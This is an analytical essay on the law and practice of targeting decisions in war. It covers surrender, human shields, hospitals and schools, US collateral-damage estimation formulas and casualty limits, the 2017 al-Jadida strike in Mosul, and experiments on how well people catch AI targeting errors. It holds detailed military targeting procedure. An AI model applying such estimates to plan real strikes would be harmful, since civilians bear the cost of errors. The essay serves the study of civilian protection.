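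Thermal cameras can show that a man is lying still two metres from his rifle, but not whether he is unconscious, hiding, or waiting for someone to come closer. Surrender is even harder to recognise, because both sides have to understand the signal. Scharre considers a machine instructed to spare anyone who raises his arms and waves a white cloth. The enemy has no way of knowing that the machine requires this signal, which may not mean surrender where he comes from. Fighters who learn the signal can also use it to fake surrender and keep advancing. Scharre argues that people can often see through this trick because they understand what is happening around them. He presents the view that this difficulty alone justifies banning machines that target people, but doesn't commit to it.

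Soldiers can resolve the doubt by ordering the man, from behind cover, to throw his weapon away, show his hands and walk towards them slowly. Each order he follows or ignores is new evidence. A drone crew cannot take him prisoner, but it can hold fire and keep him in view until troops arrive. In a city, the crew may lose sight of him if he crawls into a stairwell.

### Civilians as shields

Living above the garage does not by itself make the families human shields. They keep their civilian protection even if fighters chose the garage to hide behind them, and so do people whom fighters force to stay.

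The status of voluntary human shields is more contentious. The ICRC distinguishes volunteers who physically obstruct an attack from those who are only a legal obstacle to it. Its experts considered a woman who hid two fighters behind her billowing robe so that they could shoot from behind her. A crowd that fills a bridge to stop ground troops from pursuing insurgents is also a physical obstacle, and the ICRC thinks it would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities, though troops could usually clear the bridge without shooting anyone. People who stand on a roof to shield a building do not obstruct a bomb. They only make the strike harder to justify, which in the ICRC's view shows that they are still protected. The experts could not agree on when volunteers lose protection, and an attacker who believes that those on the roof have lost it will leave them out of the expected civilian toll.

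A drone can count the people on a roof and record when they came up. It may also film an armed man at the foot of the stairs turning people back, which would be good evidence of coercion. The absence of such a man proves little about whether they chose to be there, since someone who has stayed with a father who can't manage the stairs looks exactly like a voluntary human shield from above.

To find out whether residents are staying by choice, an officer could try to phone them, offer them a safe route and enough time to use it, and watch whether they leave. Some would stay anyway, out of fear or because they had nowhere to go, so staying after a warning does not make a person a voluntary human shield. It makes sense to count everyone in the building as a civilian before an air strike, because wrongly treating a civilian as a shield can't be corrected afterwards.

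### A hospital or school said to be in military use

Hospitals have stronger protection than other civilian buildings. *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (Rao and Breitegger, 2025), by two ICRC lawyers, sets out how a hospital can lose it. Someone must be using the hospital for acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its medical work. The attacker must then give a warning, with a reasonable deadline where appropriate, and the people responsible must ignore it. Even then, the building must meet the ordinary definition of a military objective before it can be attacked, and the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply. The ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026) urges states to reaffirm that losing special protection does not in itself make a hospital a lawful target, because warring parties often use claims of lost protection to mask deliberate attacks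 on health care.

Much of what looks military in a hospital is legally harmless. Rao and Breitegger list armed sentries, staff with light weapons for self-defence, wounded fighters, and small arms that staff have taken from the wounded and not yet handed over. An ammunition store, an observation post, a firing position or a shelter for healthy fighters does count as harmful. If a drone films ten men with rifles going through the main entrance, they may be taking the building over or carrying in a badly wounded friend. The video may not show which, and the answer could depend on whether they leave again.

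The warning is therefore also a way to find out whether the hospital is being misused. An attacker may skip the warning for other civilian objects when circumstances do not permit one, but military necessity does not excuse skipping it for a hospital, even though the attacker loses surprise. Rao and Breitegger say that the warning should leave time to stop the misuse, evacuate patients and correct a mistaken accusation. If software has proposed the hospital as a target, the hospital director's reply may be the only check by someone who has been inside. A useful warning would name the building and the suspected act, reach the people in charge, and give them enough time to answer. If the misuse stops, the attacker is not allowed to take any military action against the hospital. Evacuation is itself dangerous. In the lawyers' invented example, staff move 90 per cent of a hospital's 600 patients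 after an attack, and 20 critically ill people die on the way or soon afterwards.

Schools have no equivalent rule and get only the ordinary protection of civilian objects. A school with no lessons may be full of displaced families, so an empty playground is weak evidence of military use. Old records are also weak evidence, and outdated intelligence was the likely cause of the 2026 strike on the school in Iran, which, according to Marijan, killed at least 157 people, most of them pupils. Taking new pictures on a school morning is an easy precaution against that kind of error.

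### A fighter at home with his family

An army may attack a member of an armed group while he is asleep, provided that fighting is his continuing role. The ICRC says, for example, that an insurgent commander does not become a civilian when he leaves his weapons and uniform behind to visit relatives in government territory. If he did, members of armed groups could be "farmers by day and fighters by night", protected for part of each day, while soldiers remained targets around the clock. But a shoemaker who joined one ambush and has gone back to his shop is protected at home, as is the group's fundraiser. Location data showing that their phones arrive at home addresses after dark does not distinguish the commander from the shoemaker or the fundraiser.

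The commander's family does not share his status. Cooking his dinner doesn't count as taking part in the fighting, so his wife is still a civilian, and so are the children upstairs. The rule of proportionality governs how many of their deaths an attack on him could lawfully cause.

Phone and camera records can suggest that the commander has come home, though his brother may be carrying the phone. They are much weaker evidence of whether he still fights. A man can leave an armed group without announcing it, by staying away for good and returning to civilian life, and a two-year-old file won't reflect that. So the army first needs recent evidence of his role. It then needs to learn who sleeps in the house, which may take several nights of watching. If he drives off alone every morning, the army can attack him on the road and spare the household.

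An army may also be able to arrest a target instead of killing him. The ICRC maintains that even against a lawful target, an attacker may use no more force than is actually necessary. Its experts disagreed strongly about this. Some held that soldiers may kill only when they cannot capture, and others that the law of war contains no such duty. Nobody claimed that soldiers must take extra risks to capture an enemy, or that they may kill one when there is plainly no military need. Israel's High Court of Justice has ruled that the army may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if a less harmful means is available. The court accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous.

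### The girl with the radio

Early in the Afghan war, Scharre was part of a sniper team on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border, watching for Taliban fighters. Burt (2018), in *Book review*, gives the year as 2004. The team had climbed up in the dark and found at sunrise that they were badly exposed. A girl of about five or six came out of the nearby village with a couple of goats and walked a long circle around them, looking at them. They heard the chirp of a radio and realised that she was reporting their position. She left, and some Taliban fighters soon arrived. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team had to withdraw.

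Later the soldiers talked about what to do if it happened again. They might catch the person and search for a radio to learn how much time they had. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes shooting her would have been legal, because the law of war sets no minimum age and she was scouting for the enemy. He believes it would still have been wrong. She had been pushed into a war she did not understand. He says a machine programmed to comply with the law of war would have killed her.

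The ICRC agrees that even children too young for lawful recruitment can lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, because the test is the purpose of the act, not the maturity of the person. But if the soldiers could safely have caught her, the ICRC's rule against unnecessary force would probably have made the shot unlawful as well as wrong. The ICRC experts who saw no duty to capture might have agreed with Scharre about the law.

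His remark about the machine goes too far on any of these readings. The law of war permits attacks on certain people but does not require them. An engineer could build a machine that obeys the law and never fires at a child, but somebody would have to think of that rule in advance, along with the rules for every other case in which a lawful shot would be wrong. Scharre's team needed no such rule because none of them thought of shooting the girl. The fighters did come, and the men who had let the scout go bore the consequences.

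### What a machine could do better

Nearly every precaution in these cases takes time and calm, and a soldier in a street may have neither. In Scharre's example, someone walks towards a soldier in an alley. The stranger could be a civilian with a question or a bomber with an explosive vest under his coat, and a soldier who waits to find out may die. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to avoid being destroyed, so it can let the stranger come close, speak to him, and take the blast if he is a bomber.

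That ought to change the legal standard too. The ICRC says that how sure an attacker must be depends partly on how urgent the situation is and how much a mistake would harm the attacker's own forces. If none of the attacker's soldiers are in the alley, there is much less excuse for shooting when in doubt.

Small Wars Journal notes that software can also combine drone video, intercepted signals and other feeds from a city faster than any person could, while a soldier behind a wall sees only one street. Software does not act out of panic or revenge. Stewart and Hinds, who are wary of most claims made for military AI, mention proposals for tools designed solely to warn troops that civilians are present or to recognise protective emblems such as the red cross.

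This is a good argument for sending a robot down the alley, but a weaker one for letting the robot decide, because a person operating it by radio is just as safe and can wait just as long. The case for letting it decide is stronger where jamming has cut the link or events move too fast for an operator, though when events move that fast, the robot can't wait either.

Waiting also has to be a deliberate policy. Stewart and Hinds describe "tactical patience", which means slowing down to reduce civilian casualties, and quote military guidance that "the longer you wait and observe the more you will know". But armies want AI mostly so they can act faster than the enemy. Supporters of AI reply that time saved on paperwork leaves more time to watch the target. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies, because people come to understand a situation by working through it and lose some of that understanding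 when a machine does the work.

More sensors could show that the rifle is a shovel, or that four children went into the house at dusk and did not come out. They would help less in finding out why the man on the balcony made his call, or whom the guard at the garage is afraid of. Someone usually has to ask to learn those things. A robot with a loudspeaker could ask, but a person or a machine would still have to judge whether the answer was true.

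## Weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage

Suppose the analysts are now sure that there are rockets in the garage, but families still live on the three floors above it. The army has to predict how many of them a strike would kill or injure, and then decide whether destroying the rockets is worth that harm. Armed forces make the prediction using collateral damage estimation, which takes into account the weapon, the buildings and the time of day. They have no such procedure for the decision, although a casualty limit set in advance can look like one.

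### How analysts arrive at a number

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for American analysts since replaced by a classified edition, describes the procedure in detail. Analysts have to answer five questions. Have they identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method spare them and still achieve the objective? If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect? Is that harm excessive, or does the decision belong to someone more senior?

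Analysts draw a boundary around the target to find out who is within range, at a distance that allows for the weapon's effects and its likely aiming error. If nothing civilian lies inside, the estimate is "low" and they stop. Otherwise they repeat the test with better information and tighter restrictions on the attack, through up to five levels. The first level uses one distance large enough for any conventional weapon in the US inventory, and later levels use the distance for a particular bomb and fuse. Up to level three, a person standing in the open beyond the boundary should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Level four concerns blast damage to buildings, so the analyst must also find out what the neighbouring walls are made of. The garage goes to level five whichever bomb is used, because a building that serves both fighters and families counts as "dual-use".

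Analysts can reduce the expected harm by changing the fuse, the direction of approach or the aimpoint. A delayed fuse makes the bomb explode inside the building or underground, where walls or soil absorb many of the fragments. A fuse that sets the bomb off in the air does less damage to nearby buildings but is more dangerous to anyone in the street. Most fragments fly forward, so the direction of approach affects where they land. Moving the aimpoint a few metres may put a neighbouring house out of range. Each of these measures can make the strike more likely to fail or put the aircrew at greater risk.

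At level five, the analyst estimates casualties for each affected building:

Expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from tables that list kinds of building by day, by night and during special events. The casualty factor is 0.25 for a neighbouring building that only the outer half of the danger zone reaches, and 1 for a closer building or a dual-use target. With invented figures for the garage, the sum looks like this:

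| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Factor | Casualties, day / night |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flats above the garage | 6,000 | 1.5 / 4 | 1 | 9 / 24 |
| Bakery next door | 500 | 12 / 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 / 0.25 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 11 / 25 |

If the limit is 15, the analyst records the strike as "low" and adds "day attack only". "Low" means only that the estimated 11 casualties are within the limit. If the limit is 10, the estimate is "high" at any hour. Under the 2015 rules, a "high" estimate made the garage a "sensitive" target, which needed approval from Washington unless a commander already had delegated authority.

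The estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of people inside. If relatives from other districts have moved into every flat and doubled the density, the daytime estimate rises from 11 to 20. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures. The 2015 instruction allowed pictures of the area to be up to 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, which is long enough for a district to empty or fill up. Most strikes in Iraq and Syria also had to be quick, and for these an observer or aircrew could give a spoken estimate, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a degraded form of the procedure.

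The estimate leaves out people who happen to be passing, though the analyst should count a crowd that forms outside the bakery every morning. It also leaves out malfunctioning weapons and secondary explosions, in which a bomb sets off something already at the site. If there are rockets in the garage, a secondary explosion may be the greatest danger. In June 2015, coalition aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the resulting explosion destroyed 136 buildings and severely damaged 127, according to the U.S. military's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015). The Intercept (2022) pointed out that estimates omit such explosions even when the target is a bomb factory. The Joint Chiefs explained that nobody can predict them consistently, and told commanders to keep the extra risk in mind.

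They also warned against presenting the result as a precise "casualty count". French doctrine from CICDE (2014), the armed forces' centre for concepts and doctrine, similarly treats the estimate as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework. Even the best estimate is useless if the army has identified the wrong building, and a footnote in the American instruction attributes most incidents of collateral damage to mistaken identification of the target.

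### Limits set in advance

The American name for the limit in the garage example was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traces it to a missed chance to strike the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, on 7 October 2001. A drone had found Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, was sure that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida replied that Gersten couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away. Gersten told Defense Daily that commanders then wanted a number agreed beforehand, so that a general could fire without further argument if, for example, the limit was six and four people were present.

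In Iraq in 2003, the limit on expected civilian deaths per strike was 30. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) cites a former officer who recalled limits as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq from 2007, and nine in Afghanistan in 2010. Against the Islamic State group (ISIS), the limit for most targets had long been zero, but by early 2016 some areas had limits of up to ten. These higher limits could apply to a single city block and last only a few hours. Israel reportedly used its own limits in Gaza.

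There is no standard method for setting the limit on expected civilian deaths. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a mixture of strategy, law and the subjective assessments of soldiers, lawyers and officials. The limit determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Killing nine civilians to stop one rifleman could be disproportionate even under a limit of ten, while a strike above the limit might be lawful if the target were important enough.

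In practice, though, much of the decision is made when the limit is set. Whoever chose ten weighed civilian lives against military gain in general terms, before anyone knew about the garage. The officer on duty may do little more than check that the estimate is below ten. The limit also applies to each strike separately. A hundred strikes, each expected to harm nine civilians, would all fall within it, even though nobody had approved an expected total of 900.

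Asking a superior for permission to exceed the limit may not add much scrutiny. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and said Austin agreed every time he asked. Gersten may have called only when he had a strong case, and the prospect of waking a general probably discouraged weak ones. But if the general always agrees, having to call him does little more than discourage weak requests.

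### The strike in al-Jadida

On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraqi special forces began an assault on part of al-Jadida, a district of western Mosul held by 35 to 40 ISIS fighters. Two snipers on the second floor of a house were firing on the advancing troops. Iraqi commanders asked for an air strike, and a coalition cell in Erbil examined the request. The cell's officer in charge chose a GBU-38, a 500-pound-class guided bomb containing 192 pounds (87 kg) of explosive, with a delayed fuse. He expected its effects to stay on the second floor. The bomb struck at 8.24, less than an hour and a half into the assault, and the house collapsed.

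Isler (2017), the US Air Force general who investigated the strike, found in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* that it killed both snipers, 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more next door. He could not establish what had happened to another 36 people, so Airwars records the coalition as conceding between 105 and 141 civilian deaths. Iraqi civil defence had first put the toll at 278, according to *Pentagon Admits U.S. Airstrike in Mosul Killed 105 Iraqi Civilians* (Democracy Now!, 2017).

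Isler concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that ISIS had stored at the back of the second floor, which amounted to more than four times the bomb's own charge. Investigators found traces of explosives that a GBU-38 does not contain, and the crater was at the rear of the house, although the bomb had entered at the front. Later analysis suggested that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 per cent of the building. The finding comes from the side that dropped the bomb, but the crater's position is hard to explain without a second explosion.

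So the specialists, though roughly right about the bomb, were disastrously wrong about the house. Isler's summary includes no figure for the casualties they expected, but Isler explained that neither the Iraqi observers nor the coalition's sensors had seen the families go in. ISIS had driven them from their own homes, and a well-known neighbour had offered them shelter. An officer who approved strikes in another area told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that his staff checked for civilians using scans, including surveillance video. In al-Jadida, bad weather had blocked drone video of the house for two days, Defense Daily reports, and Central Command received conflicting information about whether the risk to civilians was high.

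In Isler's view, the approving officer could not have predicted what happened. That is a fair point about the exact toll but a less convincing one about the danger. The coalition had watched ISIS evict families and plant explosives in the district. The evicted families had to shelter somewhere, and a house in an area prepared for battle might well contain explosives.

AI could have helped most with this step. A program that tracked the evictions might have warned that many people had left their homes and that nobody had seen them leave the district. Aggregated phone data might have shown dozens of phones in one house, if people still had phones and a signal. Garlasco has worked with an American university on tools that use such data. Software could also have searched records of earlier strikes in Mosul to see how often a bombed position exploded with far more force than the bomb could account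 for. AI could not have recovered two days of missing video, and it could have done little to improve the choice of bomb.

How the software reported its estimate would have mattered too. Suppose it had found a 5 per cent chance that 100 civilians were in the house and a 95 per cent chance that none were. The average is five, which is under a limit of ten. An officer who saw only the average might have approved the strike, while one who saw the 5 per cent chance of killing 100 civilians might have looked for another way to deal with the snipers.

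No program could have determined for the officer how much risk to civilians a strike on two snipers justified. In documents released later, Isler wrote that the officer would have refused the strike if he had known how many people were inside. That settles the extreme case, but an officer given an estimate of six civilians would still have to decide whether to strike.

### Why proportionality is not a sum

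To settle the case of six civilians by arithmetic, the officer would need to measure both sides in the same unit. If that unit were lives, and the snipers would otherwise have killed ten Iraqi soldiers, six deaths would be fewer than ten. But someone has to decide whether a soldier's life and a civilian's count equally here. Counting lives also leaves out injuries and wrecked homes on one side, and the value of capturing the district on the other.

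The military advantage of a strike depends on the commander's plan as well as on the target. Two snipers holding up an assault matter more than the same two snipers on a street the army plans to bypass. Destroying one of three bridges may achieve nothing unless the other two are also destroyed, so the value of each depends on whether the commander intends to bomb the rest. A program could store a score for "sniper" or "bridge", but it would be out of date as soon as the plan changed.

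Plans can also change to spare civilians. Isler treated the assault in al-Jadida as necessary for clearing Mosul and held that the snipers, if left alone, would have caused unacceptable losses. Chappell (2017) reported for NPR that, within weeks of the strike, Iraqi and American officials said they would slow the offensive and carry out fewer air strikes. If the advance could go more slowly, killing the two snipers that morning offered somewhat less military advantage than it had seemed to.

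Officers who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what is excessive. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by people who had served in military operations, acknowledges that the balance a person strikes inevitably reflects their perspective. Some answers can still be better than others. Judges, for example, decide whether a prison sentence is excessive without a formula, by comparing cases and giving reasons that others can criticise.

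Some options can be compared without a common unit for civilian deaths and military advantage. If a smaller bomb is just as likely to destroy the rockets and would endanger four people instead of 11, it is the better choice regardless of how important the rockets are. The duty to take precautions calls for this kind of comparison, and software could search hundreds of combinations of bomb, fuse, angle and hour for a safer option. Civilian deaths have to be weighed against military advantage when the option that is safer for the families also makes it more likely that some rockets survive.

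### The argument over numbers

Dorsey fears that AI will obscure the difference between estimating harm and judging it. She accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians, but sees them as the latest step in a long effort to turn legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and models, such as the casualty limit. She argues that the speed and scale of AI could entrench an "illusion of precision warfare". A commander might treat the legal question as answered once the estimate falls below the limit.

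The garage estimate shows how this illusion of precision could arise. The figure of 11 depends on a guess about how many people live in a flat, a casualty factor that can only be 1 or 0.25, and the assumption that the rockets will not explode. If software displayed 10.5 instead, the figure would look more exact but would be based on no more information about the families. The software could also produce such figures for a hundred buildings before anyone had checked the first.

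Yet some of the people who have worked hardest on civilian harm want explicit numbers. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a limit forces officials to discuss, before they enter a war, what level of civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower limits lead to fewer civilian deaths. Explicit numbers also let a reviewer notice when commanders in neighbouring districts apply very different standards, and ask why one accepted ten deaths where another accepted none.

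David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, objects that a limit of zero expected civilian deaths demands far more than the law does, prolongs wars and gives groups such as ISIS more time to commit atrocities. His objection applies more to very low limits than to limits in general. The Pentagon abolished its limits in 2018, saying it had found them neither effective nor useful.

Estimates of civilian deaths can be checked only by comparing them with actual deaths. Garlasco said that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon make this comparison. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool, because civilian deaths have so many causes. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying that the tools needed checking because predicted and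 actual harm did differ.

An army could run a simple check by taking 200 strikes with an estimate of zero and sending investigators to find out how many had harmed a civilian. If 30 had, an estimate of zero would really mean a 15 per cent chance of harming someone, and commanders ought to know that before the next strike. The check requires numerical estimates, so it would not work for strikes that officers had merely called acceptable. Official casualty counts would be a poor substitute for the investigators. The Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, includes in its annual report only cases in which it has concluded that civilian casualties were more likely than not.

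The case for recording an estimate of civilian deaths is therefore stronger than the case for a fixed limit. A written range, with its assumptions and the commander's reasons for accepting it, lets others test the prediction and challenge the judgement. A limit adds consistency, but it can also encourage an officer to stop thinking once the estimate falls below it.

### Harm that comes later

The garage estimate covers only people the bomb itself might hurt. A strike can also kill people weeks later and several kilometres away by cutting off something they depend on. Suppose the bomb brings down a power line behind the garage. The district's water pumps stop, families start drinking from a dirty well, and small children fall ill. The hospital runs its incubators on a generator, but they stop when the fuel runs out.

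A formula based on floor area gives a pylon a value of zero. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts had to try to spare civilian power lines. If they could not, and nothing else civilian was at risk, the estimate was still "low". The procedure did cover some indirect harm, as specialists estimated casualties from flooding after damage to dams or raised canals, and from clouds of toxic or radioactive material, and analysts added these estimates to the total. Slow harm from a failed water supply is harder to calculate, because it depends on the weather, the repair crews and whether fighters take the hospital's fuel.

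The law limits the civilian harm an attacker may expect to cause, but sets no date by which that harm must occur. Legal scholars and humanitarian groups have argued that the assessment should include foreseeable long-term effects, though it is unclear how far ahead a commander must look. Attackers already look ahead when they assess military advantage. Isler, for example, linked the strike on two snipers to the eventual liberation of Mosul. If the advantage includes a strike's contribution to a whole campaign, it is inconsistent to count only the civilians who die that day.

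Later harm also builds up from one strike to the next. A city may lose three of its four power lines with little trouble, then lose all its water when the fourth is hit, even though each strike had the same low estimate of harm. AI could be especially useful here, because a model of the network could show that the line behind the garage is the last one feeding the hospital. The model would need data on which pumps have generators and how much fuel is left, and its predictions might still range from 20 deaths to 400, depending on how soon engineers could repair the line. The commander would have to weigh that range against rockets that the enemy might fire tonight. But knowing about the line might also make the choice easier, since the army could move the aimpoint or agree to let a repair crew through.

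## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The commander who weighs the strike on the garage works from a target file, a casualty estimate and perhaps a model of the power network. Software may have helped to produce all of them, and armies expect the people who review them to catch the software's errors. Reviewers can show *automation bias*, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. They can also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, and reject a machine's advice when it is right.

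When software labels a bakery's van as a rocket truck and an analyst approves it as a target without a proper look, psychologists call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, the software's records might lack a kindergarten behind a garage, so no warning appears and the analyst doesn't think to check. Algorithm aversion can be just as dangerous for civilians. An analyst might dismiss a correct warning that there are children upstairs because last week's warning was false. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) write in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that people distrust a system more once it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) studied people who preferred human forecasters to more accurate formulas, and wrote that researchers knew very little about when and why this happens.

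### Two kinds of shootdown

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own wrong judgement. The ship's recorded data show the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending, so some of them may have misread the system rather than distrusted it.

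During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and then an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to failures in the automated systems meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The operators also made mistakes, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

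The Vincennes crew could have saved the airliner by believing their system, but the Patriot crews killed the airmen after believing theirs. Telling all crews to trust their machines more, or less, would have prevented one kind of accident and made the other more likely. The crews needed a way to check, in the time available, whether the system was right about that particular aircraft.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

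Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults use such advice, with 1,000 participants in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with ten seconds for each, or seven in the harder rounds. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively trained and tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

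People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They were most likely to change them when the advice came from a fully trained human, but they followed a half-trained algorithm more often than a half-trained human. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Reliance on its advice peaked among those with roughly average knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a short introductory course could make some operators overconfident.

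These figures measure how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them, because about half of the advice was correct. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, because they struggled to tell the aircraft apart. On average, they had got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough for participants to check the answer themselves.

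| | West Point cadets | Members of the public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates of 3.9 per cent for the cadets and 9.0 per cent for the public are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The advice was wrong in about half of the trials, so the rates roughly double when only those trials count. With further adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets received wrong advice in only a few hundred trials, so their true rate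 could plausibly lie anywhere between 4.4 and 12.1 per cent. The range for the public is 15.0 to 21.3 per cent. The adjusted estimates are the relevant figures for an army that wants to know how often a reviewer will go along with a wrong proposal.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated than the public, and suggest that military education may be the reason. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they knew about the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested. Whether that adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public. The gap in following wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores. But West Point chooses its students carefully, and the cadets took the test three years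 after the public did, so the study can't show whether their education caused the difference.

The figure of about 45 per cent for unheeded correct advice is not a reliable measure of how often people refuse good advice, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues classify these cases as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and four of the nine versions of the experiment involved AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it apparently includes nearly all of these, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the advice "enemy" and kept the answer would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their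 measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

### When people can check, and when they can't

Participants in the easier aircraft rounds could look at the picture again, but those in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) could not. In its simulated drone missions, they saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, which agreed or disagreed with theirs at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them when it introduced itself that it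 could be wrong.

In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases when a robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67.3 per cent. Their first answers had been right 72.1 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 65.0 per cent online. After the robot disagreed, accuracy was 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and 41.3 per cent online, and the online figure is worse than guessing. Random disagreement can lower accuracy because, when people are usually right, it contradicts more right answers than wrong ones.

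The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, a machine that showed its answer only in a text box still led people to reverse 65.1 per cent of the identifications it contradicted. Participants' doubt about their own memory mattered more. Those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100 beforehand, compared with about 66 for those who kept them. It is reasonable for an unsure person to defer to a competent adviser, but participants couldn't easily find out that this one was useless, because they never learned whether their answers had been right. An analyst who approves a target and never hears whether it was the right one is in a similar position.

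An Australian experiment gave people a much better view. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared near the patrol with, for example, a rifle or a camera. The cadets could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

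The labels, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, so the study gives no support to either the hope that such labels help people or the fear that they mislead them. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to ignore the labels. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, and the labels only named objects and did not recommend shooting.

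People therefore seem to resist wrong advice best when they can see the evidence for themselves, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. If this explanation is correct, people reviewing target files will probably find it hard to catch the software's mistakes. The analyst reading about the bakery driver sees only the software's selection and summary of his calls and journeys, and has no video clip that would show whether he is a fighter.

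### Approving a strike

The largest of the military experiments found aversion to the AI system rather than automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, used a replica of an AI system for military targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, according to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* by Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers. The difference was greatest when expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

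Shereshevsky uses the result to challenge legal scholars who assume that people will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes. He warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. It is still strong evidence that automation bias is not inevitable, because the participants were military personnel and the decision resembled a real one. They may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being studied, as a commenter on Schneier on Security suggested.

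A lower approval rate does not mean that people are better at catching errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a suspicious reviewer refuses one in five without being able to tell which are wrong. The reviewer will refuse about 20 wrong targets and 180 right ones, and approve the other 80 wrong ones. Similarly, extra detail that makes people more willing to approve a strike is an improvement only if the strike is sound. According to the abstract, explanations led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

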